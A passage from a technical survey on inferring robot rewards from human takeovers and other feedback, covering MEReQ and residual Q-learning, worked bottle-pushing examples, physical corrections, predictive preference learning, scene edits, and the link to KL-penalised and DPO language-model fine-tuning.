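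4. Run $\hat\pi$ in the simulator and estimate the gradient $\nabla L(\theta_R)$.
5. If the gradient is smaller in size than a threshold $\epsilon$, return to step 2.
6. Otherwise, move the weights to $\theta_R + \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_R)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
7. Use residual Q-learning to update $\hat\pi$ for the new weights, then return to step 4.

Step 7 always builds on the original prior $\pi$, not the previous round's policy, so the weights remain a single estimate of the difference from the original robot, which later rounds refine. The default version also adds the pseudo-expert samples to the expert segments in step 4. Chen and colleagues' experiments kept expert segments from all earlier rounds because the imitation methods they compared against did the same.

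(The published pseudocode exits the whole procedure in step 5 and tests whether the gradient itself is below $\epsilon$, which any negative gradient would satisfy. The accompanying text makes clear that only the inner loop ends, and the test makes sense only for the gradient's size.)

| Task | Steps to train the prior | Steps of residual training | $\eta$ | $\epsilon$ | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
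| Highway, simulated or human supervisor | 500,000 | 40,000 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.8 |
| Bottle pushing, simulated or real | 50,000 | 20,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Erasing, simulated | 50,000 | 20,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Pillow grasping, simulated | 50,000 | 20,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Pillow grasping, real | 50,000 | 20,000 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

In the experiments with people, the outer loop ended when the intervention rate fell to 5%. Each round consisted of ten runs on the arm or 50 runs of 40 steps on the highway. The settings suggest that the weights change after every 1,000 steps of policy training, which would allow up to 20 updates in 20,000 steps. The policy in step 4 is therefore only partly trained for the current weights. This avoids most of the computation needed to solve a full reinforcement learning problem for each update, but the estimated gradient lags behind the weights.

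### The three pushes again

In the earlier example, a person pushed a bottle at height 0 eight times and at height 0.5 twice, for an average height of 0.1. Now suppose the robot has a prior policy that chooses heights 0, 0.5 and 1 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. There is only one decision, so $Q_R$ is just the residual reward, and with both temperatures at 1 the adapted policy is

$$\hat\pi(h) = \frac{\pi(h)\,e^{wh}}{0.2 + 0.3\,e^{w/2} + 0.5\,e^{w}},$$

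where $w$ is the residual weight on height.

At the start, $w$ is zero and the robot's average height is $0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.65$. The gradient adds up all ten pushes, so it is $10 \times (0.1 - 0.65) = -5.5$. With the published step size of 0.2, the first update takes $w$ to −1.1.

| Updates | Residual weight | P(0) | P(0.5) | P(1) | Expected height | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
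| 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.650 | −5.50 |
| 1 | −1.10 | 0.371 | 0.321 | 0.308 | 0.469 | −3.69 |
| 5 | −2.96 | 0.680 | 0.232 | 0.088 | 0.204 | −1.04 |
| 15 | −3.98 | 0.799 | 0.164 | 0.037 | 0.119 | −0.19 |
| Exact fit | −4.31 | 0.828 | 0.144 | 0.028 | 0.100 | 0 |

With the bottle task's threshold of 0.2, the loop stops after 15 updates at −3.98, a little short of the exact fit. Because the gradient is a sum, the same threshold is stricter when there is more data. With a hundred pushes in the same proportions, the fit would have to match the average height ten times as closely.

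The exact residual weight, −4.31, is larger in magnitude than the −3.45 that full inference gave for the same ten pushes, because it has to offset the higher probability the prior gives to high pushes as well as capture the person's dislike of them. The prior favours the high push over the low one by $\log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92$, and $-4.31 + 0.92 = -3.39$, which is close to the full estimate. The residual weight therefore depends on both the person and the robot, and would be different if the same person supervised a robot with a different policy.

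The two approaches differ much more in behaviour the person never had to correct. Full inference left the progress weight at zero, so the robot stood still about 45% of the time when it could. Suppose the prior policy stands still with probability 0.01 and divides the remaining 0.99 among the pushes as before. Standing still has a height of 0, so its share isn't reduced:

$$\hat\pi(\text{still}) = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.198 + 0.297\,e^{-2.15} + 0.495\,e^{-4.31}} = 0.04$$

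The robot now stands still 4% of the time, up from 1%, because the probability lost by the high pushes goes to everything at height 0. A low push is still about 20 times as likely as standing still, the same ratio as under the prior. If the learner also had a residual feature for progress, its gradient on the recorded pushes would be zero, as before. But a zero weight now leaves the robot's existing preference for progress unchanged, whereas under full inference it meant the robot was indifferent to progress. That is the main reason to expect MEReQ to need fewer takeovers, and it generally did in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

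### What the prior policy has to be like

The cancellation in residual Q-learning assumes that $\pi$ is the maximum-entropy policy for some reward. This is less restrictive than it sounds. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that any policy that gives every action a positive probability is optimal in this sense for some reward. There is one such reward for every possible choice of value function $V$, and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the whole set:

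$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

MEReQ assumes that, apart from the listed features, the person shares whatever reward the prior's probabilities imply. For example, a prior trained on demonstrations may rarely approach the bottle from the left because nobody happened to demonstrate it. The low log-probability of that approach then counts as a penalty on the left side, and the adapted arm avoids that side as though the person had asked it to.

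Setting $V$ to zero leaves $\alpha \log \pi$ as the simplest stand-in for the prior reward. Li and colleagues show that residual Q-learning is equivalent to ordinary maximum-entropy training on $r_R + \alpha \log \pi$. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, connect it to fine-tuning with a penalty for drifting from the prior. Despite the equivalence, the choice of method can matter in practice. When Li and colleagues trained soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, directly on the combined reward, it failed on the parking task that the residual version had learned.

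An older method, *relative entropy* inverse reinforcement learning, reaches the same formula for the three pushes without assuming that the prior optimises anything. Boularias and colleagues proposed it in 2011, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes it. The method looks for the distribution over paths that matches the person's average features while staying as close as possible to the distribution from a baseline policy. On this reading, the residual is the smallest change to the robot's behaviour that accounts for the corrections. The method also allows an approximate match, with a tolerance from Hoeffding's bound, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its true value. At 95% confidence, a standard form of the bound allows an error of 0.43 with ten pushes. The arm's behaviour would then barely change until the person had given more corrections,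 which is cautious but takes a lot of their time.

This approach doesn't work for policies that never take some actions. If the prior gives the low push zero probability, multiplying by $e^{Q_R}$ leaves it at zero, and no number of takeovers can teach the robot to push low. A probability near zero is almost as bad because it requires an extreme weight. With prior probabilities of one in a million, 0.3 and about 0.7, the height weight needed to match the person's average is about −28. A penalty that large would outweigh everything else in states where the prior spreads probability more evenly across actions.

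*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes a related point about greedy policies, which always take the action with the highest estimated value, and about versions that sometimes act at random. The action probabilities of these policies show which action is best but not how much worse the others are. This is a concern for the highway experiments because Chen and colleagues report training that prior with a Deep Q-Network, which normally learns the values of acting greedily. Exponentiating those values to get probabilities gives the older action-by-action model of behaviour, not a maximum-entropy policy. Chen and colleagues' released code also lists a variant named DQN_ME, probably for "maximum entropy", which would fit the assumption better. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by using soft Q-learning for their highway prior.

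The temperature of the prior is a separate difficulty. In the formula for the adapted policy, $\log \pi$ has a weight of $\alpha/\hat\alpha$, which decides how strongly the robot holds on to its old behaviour. Li and colleagues point out that $\alpha$ always appears multiplied by whatever weight the designer gives the prior reward, so the designer can tune the product without knowing $\alpha$. But takeovers may not help with the tuning. In the three-push example, refitting the height weight for several values of $\alpha/\hat\alpha$ gives this:

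| Weight on $\log \pi$ | Residual height weight | Average height of pushes | Chance of standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.45 | 0.10 | 45% |
| 0.5 | −3.88 | 0.10 | 16% |
| 1 | −4.31 | 0.10 | 4% |
| 2 | −5.17 | 0.10 | 0.2% |

All four settings match the person's average push, but the robot's tendency to stand still varies more than 200-fold. The first row shows full inference, which does not use the prior.

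For every arm task, Chen and colleagues set the prior's temperature to 0.035 and let the training algorithm adjust the new policy's temperature automatically. Because the priors were trained on such different rewards, this single value seems to have been chosen as a reasonable setting rather than measured, and the ratio of the two temperatures changes during training. Some evidence suggests that the method can still work with an inexact ratio. In simulated tests of a related method that learns from emergency stops, Pronovost and colleagues found near-optimal performance across a 10- to 100-fold range of weights on the prior.

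Residual Q-learning also needs the old and new tasks to have the same discount factor and dynamics, since otherwise the two $V^*(s')$ terms wouldn't cancel. Chen and colleagues trained the prior and adapted policies with matching discount factors. When the prior is learned by imitation, the demonstrators' effective discount factor may be unknown.

### Choosing the features

The designer has to supply $f_R$ before learning starts. Chen and colleagues define it as the features whose weights differ between the person and the prior. In a laboratory test, the researchers know which features those are because they wrote both rewards. With a new supervisor, the designer would have to know already what that person will object to in order to list them correctly.

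A short list of residual features makes learning easier. If height is the only one, every expert sample helps estimate a single weight, and noise in the bottle's movement during a few takeovers can't affect how the arm pushes. Part of MEReQ's advantage over a method that fits every weight may come from having this list rather than from using the prior policy, so a fair test would give both methods the same list.

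A long list of residual features brings back some of the problems of full inference. If the list includes progress, the robot would again infer from the 12-step segment of the bottle run that the person wants less progress than the prior policy delivers, because the person spends half the segment lowering the tip. The prior policy protects a skill only while the residual weights on that skill stay near zero. A penalty on large residual weights, like the one Ziebart and colleagues used for full weights, would help keep them there unless the takeovers provided clear evidence for a change. Chen and colleagues' published objective doesn't include such a penalty.

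### Comparing segments with whole runs

The most doubtful step in MEReQ is how it estimates the expected features. Chen and colleagues use the same shortcut as for full inference, scaling down the totals from whole runs of the current policy:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[f_R(\xi_k)\big] \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{n} |\xi^e_k| \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \hat\pi}\big[f_R(\xi)\big]$$

Here $T$ is the length of a run. The shortcut is biased because takeovers start in states that aren't typical of a run.

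In the earlier descent from 8 cm to 2 cm, the tip's height averaged 3.25 cm. If the learner had only this segment, the gradient would reach zero when the robot's own tip height averaged 3.25 cm. The robot would learn to push more than a centimetre too high, and the simulated supervisor in the bottle task, whose limit is 3 cm, would keep intervening. The error depends on where the takeover begins. Starting from 4 cm, the same correction averages about 2.1 cm over 12 steps, so the bias should shrink as the robot's mistakes get smaller.

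The same problem is less obvious with the distance to the goal. Suppose the bottle starts 30 cm from the goal, moves steadily until it arrives at step 60, and stays there until step 100. The distance feature averages about 0.30 over the whole run and 0.48 over steps 26–37. If the person takes over for those 12 steps and pushes at exactly the robot's pace, the feature still contributes $12 \times (0.475 - 0.295) = 2.2$ to the gradient. A learner that uses this feature would infer that the person likes the bottle to be far from the goal. But the bottle is never at the goal during a takeover because the supervisor has no reason to step in once it has arrived.

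Restarting the simulator from the recorded takeover states would remove both errors. An easy way to check how much the shortcut matters would be to estimate the gradient with and without it on the same record and compare the signs. If the signs differ for any feature, the shortcut would move that feature's weight in the wrong direction.

Even without the restarts, MEReQ relies heavily on the simulator to estimate the expected features and train the policy. Chen and colleagues list the resulting delay between rounds of supervision as a limitation, and suggest running simulations in parallel or learning from stored data.

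### Planning instead of retraining

A robot can also adapt its prior policy without any further policy training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Residual-MPPI*, replace the training step with planning while the robot runs. MPPI, or model predictive path integral control, is a method that tries out many random variations on a plan and averages the good ones. At each moment, their version does the following:

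1. It runs the prior policy forward in a model of the dynamics to get a baseline sequence of actions.
2. It makes many copies of the sequence and adds random noise to each.
3. It predicts where each copy leads and scores it by the discounted total of $r_R + \omega' \log \pi$, where $\omega'$ sets the weight on the prior.
4. It averages the copies, giving each a weight that grows exponentially with its score.
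5. The robot carries out the start of the resulting sequence, then plans again.

The $\log \pi$ term again stands in for the unknown prior reward. It also helps with a standard weakness of planning: the planner doesn't simulate anything past the end of its sequence. A good prior policy usually gives a low probability to actions that lead to trouble later, so the score reflects some consequences beyond that point.

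Wang and colleagues also tested the method without the $\log \pi$ term. On three simulated robots, removing it made almost no difference. The fourth was a four-legged robot whose prior policy ran in one direction, with an added reward for moving at right angles to that direction. The full method earned a total reward of 6,847, while the version without $\log \pi$ earned 6,104, less than the unmodified prior policy's 6,334.

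They then adapted GT Sophy 1.0, a program that has beaten the world's best players of the racing game Gran Turismo Sport. The program often cuts across the grass, so the added reward penalised leaving the track.

| Policy | Lap time (seconds) | Steps off the track | Laps of data for adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GT Sophy 1.0 | 117.8 | 93.1 | None |
| Residual-MPPI | 123.3 | 9.0 | About 2,000 |
| Residual-MPPI, dynamics model updated | 122.9 | 4.4 | About 2,100 |
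| Residual Q-learning with soft actor-critic | 130.0 | 0.9 | More than 80,000 |

Planning removed most of the off-track driving but added about five seconds to each lap. Residual Q-learning stayed on the track more reliably but drove very conservatively, and after 2,000 laps of training it couldn't yet finish a lap. The planner without the $\log \pi$ term couldn't finish one either. Wang and colleagues note that a car can avoid leaving the track simply by standing still.

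This kind of planner could shorten the wait between rounds in MEReQ, because new residual weights would take effect the next time the robot planned. The learner would still need simulated runs to estimate the expected features. It would also need a dynamics model that is accurate for the adapted behaviour, which may take the robot into states that the prior policy rarely reached. Wang and colleagues found it worth collecting extra laps for this reason. They wrote their added rewards by hand and ran every test in simulation, so it is still unknown how well planning works with weights inferred from a person's takeovers.

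## Combining interventions with other kinds of human feedback

Takeovers leave gaps in what a robot can learn. The arm learned a weight for height from the ten recorded pushes but got no evidence about progress, because every push moved the bottle. A supervisor could fill such gaps by comparing two runs, shoving the arm, hitting the emergency stop or moving an object out of the way. The maximum-entropy model can learn from all of these together if the designer describes each as a choice from a set of options.

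### Four signals described as choices

Jeon and colleagues call feedback of this kind a *reward-rational choice*. The designer has to supply two things. One is the set of options $\mathcal{C}$ that the person chose from. The other is a *grounding* $\psi$, which turns each option into a robot path, because a reward function can score a path but not the press of a button. The person then picks option $c$ with probability

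$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}} .$$

The *rationality coefficient* $\beta$ describes how reliably the person picks good options. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and at a very high $\beta$ they almost always choose the best one.

| Feedback | Options | Path that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have steered | The path itself |
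| Comparison | The two paths on show | The path itself |
| Push | Every displacement the person could have given the arm at that moment | The planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the displaced point |
| Emergency stop | Press the button, or do nothing | The path so far with the arm then frozen, or the planned path |

A takeover fits the same scheme. The person's options are all the ways of continuing from the state where they took control, including the one the robot was about to follow.

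The inferred reward can be distorted by a poor assumption about which options the supervisor was choosing among. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, treat an emergency stop as a choice among all possible stopping times, and the run ends at the stop. In the bottle task, every feature is a penalty, so ending a run sooner always improves its total reward. Under their version, we would expect supervisors to usually stop the arm immediately, and we would infer that a supervisor who waited doesn't mind the penalties. Jeon and colleagues' version avoids this problem because the frozen arm keeps collecting penalties while the bottle is short of the goal.

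### Comparing two paths

The full maximum-entropy model divides by a sum over every possible path. If the person chooses between only two paths, $A$ and $B$, the same entropy derivation applies with two terms in the sum. With $\beta = 1$,

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top f_A}}{e^{\theta^\top f_A} + e^{\theta^\top f_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta^\top (f_A - f_B)}} = \sigma\big(\theta^\top (f_A - f_B)\big),$$

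where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, and developers of language models use it to learn rewards from people's preferences between two answers.

With the fitted height weight of −3.45, the model predicts that the person prefers a push at height 0 to one at height 1 with probability $1/(1 + e^{-3.45}) = 0.969$, and to one at height 0.5 with probability 0.849. The odds match those in the three-push distribution, because removing an option doesn't change the odds between the two that remain.

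The gradient is again the chosen features minus the expected features. The expected height in the first comparison is 0.031, so choosing the low push contributes $0 - 0.031 = -0.031$, while choosing the high push contributes $1 - 0.031 = 0.969$. The surprising answer moves the weight about 31 times as far as the unsurprising one. Computing the expected features takes one line of arithmetic for a comparison but requires simulated runs for a takeover.

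If the signals are independent given the reward, their probabilities multiply:

$$P(c_1,\dots,c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c_i))}}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_i} e^{\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c))}}$$

Each kind of feedback has its own options, grounding and rationality coefficient, but they all share one reward. Suppose the person compares a push at height 0 with standing still at height 0 ten times, and picks the push nine times. Because the heights are equal, the answers depend only on the progress weight, and the best-fitting value is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. Combined with the height weight learned from the takeovers, this lowers the robot's chance of standing still from 45% to 8%.

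A learner that infers only a residual reward needs one more step, because the probability of each answer depends directly on how the unknown prior reward $r$ scores the two paths. The prior policy's log-probabilities can again stand in for it. For two complete runs from the same starting state, without discounting and with predictable results, the value terms cancel and

$$P(A) = \sigma\big(\alpha[\log \pi(A) - \log \pi(B)] + \theta_R^\top [f_R(A) - f_R(B)]\big),$$

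where $\log \pi(A)$ adds up the log-probabilities of the actions in $A$. With the three-push prior and the residual weight of −4.31, this gives 0.967 for the low push over the high one, very close to the full model's 0.969.

### Pushing the arm

An arm that shares a workspace with people usually yields when someone pushes it and then returns to its plan. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, treat the push as evidence that the plan was wrong. They extend a method that Bajcsy and colleagues first published in 2017, which works as follows:

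1. The arm computes the best path $\zeta_r$ for its current weights and follows it like a soft spring, so a person can displace it.
2. When someone pushes, the learner bends the planned path into the one the person seems to want, $\zeta_h = \zeta_r + \mu A^{-1} U$. Here $U$ is the force at the moment of the push and zero at all other times, and $\mu$ sets the size of the change. The matrix $A$ ties neighbouring points together, so they move too, while the ends stay fixed.
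3. The weights move toward the features of the bent path, $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,[f(\zeta_h) - f(\zeta_r)]$.
4. The arm plans a new path with the new weights and carries on with the task.

Suppose a plan has seven points, all 8 cm above the table, and someone pushes the middle one down by 6 cm. If $A$ penalises differences in how far neighbouring points move, the bent path has heights of 8, 6, 4, 2, 4, 6 and 8 cm. The height feature reaches 1 at 10 cm, and its total over the seven points falls from 5.6 to 3.8. With a step size of 0.1, the height weight drops by 0.18. The arm then stays lower wherever its new plan allows, including at points the push did not move.

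The update subtracts expected features from observed ones, using the single planned path in place of the average over all paths. This makes it fast enough to run while the person is still holding the arm. The full gradient shrinks to zero when the weights are right, but this update continues until the person stops pushing, so a heavy-handed person can teach too large a weight. Because the path's ends are fixed, a push also gives no information about where the path should finish.

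Losey and colleagues tested the method with ten people and a seven-jointed robot arm that carried a cup. The arm began each task with a wrong objective, which made it tilt the cup, carry it too high, or take it over a laptop. Participants tried each task twice with an arm that learned from pushes and twice with one that only yielded to them. They used significantly less force and spent less time in contact with the learning arm, which also followed the desired path more closely. Participants also rated both arms from 1 to 7, with higher scores being better.

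| Rating | Arm that only yielded | Arm that learned |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what the person wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with the person | 1.80 | 4.80 |

Participants did not find the learning arm more predictable. The study assigned their preferences by showing them the desired path before each task. It is therefore good evidence that an arm can learn a known preference from pushes, but it compared the learning arm with one that learned nothing.

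A second study, with twelve people, examined accidental corrections. Someone who pushes a cup closer to the table often tilts it as well, and the basic update learns from both changes. Losey and colleagues compared it with a version that updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. This version moved the weights in the wrong direction less often, and it ended with better weights when both tilt and height needed correcting. When only height was wrong, it protected the tilt weight from accidental changes but learned the height weight less accurately. Total force and contact time did not differ significantly between the versions. Both depend on the designer having listed the feature the person cares about.

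In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), Mehta and Losey train a single reward function on pushes, demonstrations and comparisons. They train it to score whatever the person provides above nearby alternatives, which the learner generates by adding noise to the person's path. Every signal becomes a set of comparisons, and the person can give whichever kind of feedback they like.

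### Turning a takeover into preferences about the future

A takeover also implies a comparison, because the person preferred their own action to the robot's. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) extends this comparison to states the robot has not reached yet.

Before the robot acts, a prediction model repeats its proposed action $a_n$ for ten steps, about one second, and draws the resulting path on the supervisor's screen. If the path looks bad, the person takes over with an action $a_h$. The learner then assumes that the person would prefer $a_h$ to $a_n$ in the current state and in the next $L$ predicted states $\tilde{s}_1, \dots, \tilde{s}_L$. For each of these states, it adds a penalty to the training loss:

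$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(a_h \mid \tilde{s}_i) - \beta \log \pi(a_n \mid \tilde{s}_i)\big)$$

This is the two-path model applied to two actions, with log-probabilities in place of rewards. A second term in the loss trains the policy to copy the person's actions in the states where they had control. The method trains the policy directly, without estimating a reward.

In the bottle task, an arm moving forward at 8 cm would pass through several more states at 8 cm. If the person steers down, the learner records a preference for down over forward in each of those states, even though the correction keeps the arm from reaching them. With $L = 4$, each step of human control yields five preferences, so a 12-step takeover yields 60.

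The assumption becomes less plausible further ahead. A gentle turn that avoids an obstacle 10 metres away may be far too little at 2 metres. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on how far the robot's policy falls short of the person's, with one term for states that the preferences don't cover and another for preferences that are wrong. A larger $L$ reduces the first term and increases the second. In their driving experiments, $L = 4$ worked best.

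Five students with driving licences supervised a simulated car in heavy traffic. Each interactive method trained for 10,000 steps, which took about 12 minutes with the new method.

| Method | Steps under human control | Success on new roads |
|---|---|---|
| Expert Intervention Learning | 6,900 | 1% |
| Thrifty-DAgger | 3,200 | 45% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 4,900 | 46% |
| Predictive Preference Learning | 2,900 | 76% |

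Thrifty-DAgger has the robot decide when to ask for help, and Proxy Value Propagation learns a value function that discourages behaviour likely to provoke a takeover. Human drivers succeeded on 95% of the roads. The 1% result for Expert Intervention Learning is surprising, since Spencer and colleagues used it successfully on a small real car.

Cai and colleagues also ran tests in which a trained network replaced the supervisor. On a simulated arm that wiped a table, their method reached 80% success with 200 expert samples, while the best alternative reached 58% with 2,300. On a harder assembly task, it reached 51% against 35%, with about the same amount of expert data. In the driving task, removing the preferences cut success from 81% to 42%, so the gain doesn't come only from drawing the path on the screen. A simple formula for the car's motion worked almost as well as the full simulator,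 with 78% success.

The students' main task was to prevent crashes, and their personal driving style came second, so the study shows faster learning of competence more than faster learning of preferences. Nobody has yet tested the method on a physical robot. The method may also add less to one that infers a reward, because a height penalty already applies in the predicted states.

### Moving the objects instead of the robot

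A person who pulls a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the cup beside the laptop, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Any of these changes could explain the correction. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) propose separating these explanations by having the robot replay the same motion while the person rearranges the scene until the motion becomes acceptable. Because the motion hasn't changed, its speed, length and posture can't explain the edit.

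Edits to the scene also fit the choice model. The options are arrangements of the scene, and each stands for the same motion carried out in that arrangement. In the bottle task, suppose the person stops a high push when there is a glass behind the bottle. If they accept the same push once the glass is out of the way, they were worried about the glass, not height.

The paper, from October 2026, introduces FERRET, a method that learns a new feature from *traces*. A trace is a sequence that runs from a bad situation to an acceptable one, such as a gripper moving off a laptop or a laptop moving out from under a gripper. A pairwise preference loss makes the feature's value fall along each trace. Ngui and colleagues compared an earlier method, FERL, with two kinds of network. The *relational* network receives each object's position relative to the gripper, along with labels such as "fragile" or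 "open", so moving an object left is equivalent to moving the gripper right. The *graph* networks compute relations between objects internally.

They tried three scenarios, with five random seeds for each number of traces:

- **Avoid a laptop.** All the networks learned this from robot traces, although one graph network needed more data. From scene edits, only the relational network learned a similar feature. FERL's inputs contained too little about the scene, and the graph networks marked too wide an area as bad.
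- **Avoid a laptop that has a harmless cup next to it.** No network could tell the two objects apart from robot traces. When the traces moved the laptop instead, the relational network came close to the correct feature.
- **Avoid a laptop only when carrying an open cup.** This test used robot traces, plus traces with a closed cup that expressed no preference. FERL learned the same feature for both cups, while the graph networks had almost no error for the closed one.

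The second scenario is the best evidence for scene edits, because more robot corrections of the same kind would not have helped. But the researchers made all the traces themselves, so the results don't show whether other people would find edits natural or give them accurately. An edit can also be ambiguous, since moving the laptop changes its distance from the cup as well as from the gripper. FERRET learns what the feature is, but weights are still needed to represent how much it matters to the person.

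### The same problem in language-model fine-tuning

Developers who fine-tune a language model on human preferences usually start from a model $\pi$ that already writes well. They learn a reward $r_R$ from comparisons between answers and train a new policy $\hat\pi$ to earn it. To keep the new model from losing its old abilities, they add a *KL penalty*, which grows as the new policy's probabilities move away from the old ones. With a penalty of strength $\tau$, and leaving out discounting, the objective is

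$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\sum_t \Big[r_R - \tau \log\frac{\hat\pi}{\pi}\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\sum_t \big[r_R + \tau \log \pi\big] + \tau\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\sum_t \big[-\log \hat\pi\big].$$

The last sum is the entropy of the new policy, so the penalised objective is ordinary maximum-entropy training on the reward $r_R + \tau \log \pi$. Residual Q-learning takes this form when $\log \pi$ replaces the unknown prior reward.

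Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Residual Policy Gradient* when the two problems are the same. The old policy must be the maximum-entropy policy for some reward $r$, both the old and new policies must have temperature $\tau$, and the two rewards must have equal weight. Training with the KL penalty then gives the maximum-entropy policy for $r + r_R$, as if the developer had known the original reward and added the new one to it. For a language model, $r$ would be an implicit reward behind human writing, which the original model has approximately learned to follow.

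The same reasoning leads to Direct Preference Optimization, a popular method that fine-tunes a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. If each answer is a single choice, the best policy is $\hat\pi \propto \pi\, e^{r_R/\tau}$, so

$$r_R = \tau \log \frac{\hat\pi}{\pi} + \text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

Substituting this into the two-path model cancels the constant, because both answers are to the same prompt. The developer can then fit $\hat\pi$ directly to people's choices.

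The equivalence fails if the temperatures don't match. With the three-push prior at a temperature of 1 and a residual weight of −4.31, a penalty of strength 1 gives an average height of 0.10, as before. A penalty of strength 2 counts the prior reward twice and also makes the new policy more random, so the average height rises to 0.30.

Because the conditions for the equivalence often fail in practice, Wang and colleagues suggest setting the weight on $\log \pi$ and the entropy of the new policy separately. They compared this with the usual KL penalty on three simulated robots that had to satisfy an added requirement. The table gives the total reward, including the reward for the added requirement, for the best of five training runs.

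| Robot | Prior policy | KL penalty | Separate settings | Trained on the full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 5,357 | 5,419 | 5,488 | 5,556 |
| Hopper | 5,134 | 3,864 | 4,401 | 5,143 |
| Ant | 4,875 | 4,019 | 5,568 | 6,185 |

On the hopper, both methods did worse than the unchanged prior policy. Wang and colleagues attribute this to violated assumptions. One likely violation is that their policies use the same spread of actions in every state. A given deviation then receives the same log-probability penalty everywhere, although it may be harmless in one state and cause a fall in another.

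The ant result is weaker evidence against KL penalties than it looks. Wang and colleagues set the KL penalty to 0.0001, the prior's entropy setting, whereas the version with separate settings gave $\log \pi$ a weight of 0.01. They don't report results with a KL penalty of 0.01, which might have closed much of the gap.

### Weighting signals by reliability

A supervisor may answer comparisons almost perfectly but steer badly with an unfamiliar controller. The joint model therefore uses a separate $\beta$ for each kind of feedback, and the learner has to get these values roughly right.

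Overestimating $\beta$ is worse than underestimating it. Suppose the person picks the worse of two paths whose true rewards differ by 1. With an assumed $\beta$ of 1, the true reward gives this mistake a probability of 27%, so the mistake is only weak evidence against that reward. With an assumed $\beta$ of 10, the probability is about 1 in 22,000, and almost any other reward that explains the choice will fit better. Ghosal and colleagues prove that a mistake makes the true reward exponentially less likely as the assumed $\beta$ grows. If the person never makes mistakes, though, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones however low the assumed $\beta$ is, and a low $\beta$ only makes the inference less certain, so it needs more data.

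Ghosal and colleagues measure $\beta$ by giving people a known reward to aim for, recording their feedback, and choosing the value of $\beta$ that makes that feedback most likely. They tried this with seven people in a small grid world where slippery controls made demonstrations difficult. Using the fitted values instead of assuming $\beta = 1$ improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request.

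The person's reliability also affects what the robot should ask for. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were most informative at first and comparisons later. But Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons can be more informative from the start if the person is unreliable, even if they are equally unreliable at demonstrations and comparisons. An error-prone demonstrator can take many paths that reveal little about the reward, whereas a comparison can offer two paths that distinguish between the likely reward functions.

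Adding more kinds of feedback doesn't always help. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, and trained a separate reward model on each. Noise damaged the models trained on ratings and comparisons more than those trained on descriptions of groups of similar situations. They then combined all six models, either with a plain average or by giving more weight to the more certain models. On one simulated robot, the combination matched the best single kind of feedback. On another, it did no better than the average single kind, and sometimes worse. Weighting by certainty is imperfect because a person who makes the same mistake every time can produce a confident but unreliable model.

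A robot in use may not need a calibration session, because the learner can estimate the relative reliability of two kinds of feedback that involve the same features. With only one kind, it can't separate $\beta$ from the overall size of the weights. Suppose the ten recorded pushes give a height weight of −3.45, but the person prefers the low push to the high one in only eight of ten comparisons. The comparisons alone would give a weight of $-\ln 4 = -1.39$. If both kinds of feedback reflect the same preference, comparisons have a $\beta$ of $1.39/3.45 = 0.40$ relative to pushes. If the learner instead treated both as equally reliable, it would estimate a weight of about −2.2, and its average push would be about twice as high as the person's.

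The joint formula also treats every signal as independent evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) instead interprets a series of pushes together, since one push may continue or undo another. Similarly, the 60 preferences from a 12-step takeover may all come from one decision. If the learner counts them separately, that decision can outweigh 50 careful comparisons. A crude correction is to divide each takeover's log-likelihood by the number of preferences drawn from it, which keeps a long takeover from counting for more just because the arm moves slowly.

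## How the inferred preferences can be wrong, and how to tell

An inferred reward can fit every recorded takeover and still be wrong. The error may stay hidden until the robot gets a new tool, or it may already be evident because the supervisor keeps intervening however long the robot trains. More takeovers of the same kind rarely fix either problem, so it helps to identify the cause before asking the supervisor for more.

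### Different rewards, same behaviour

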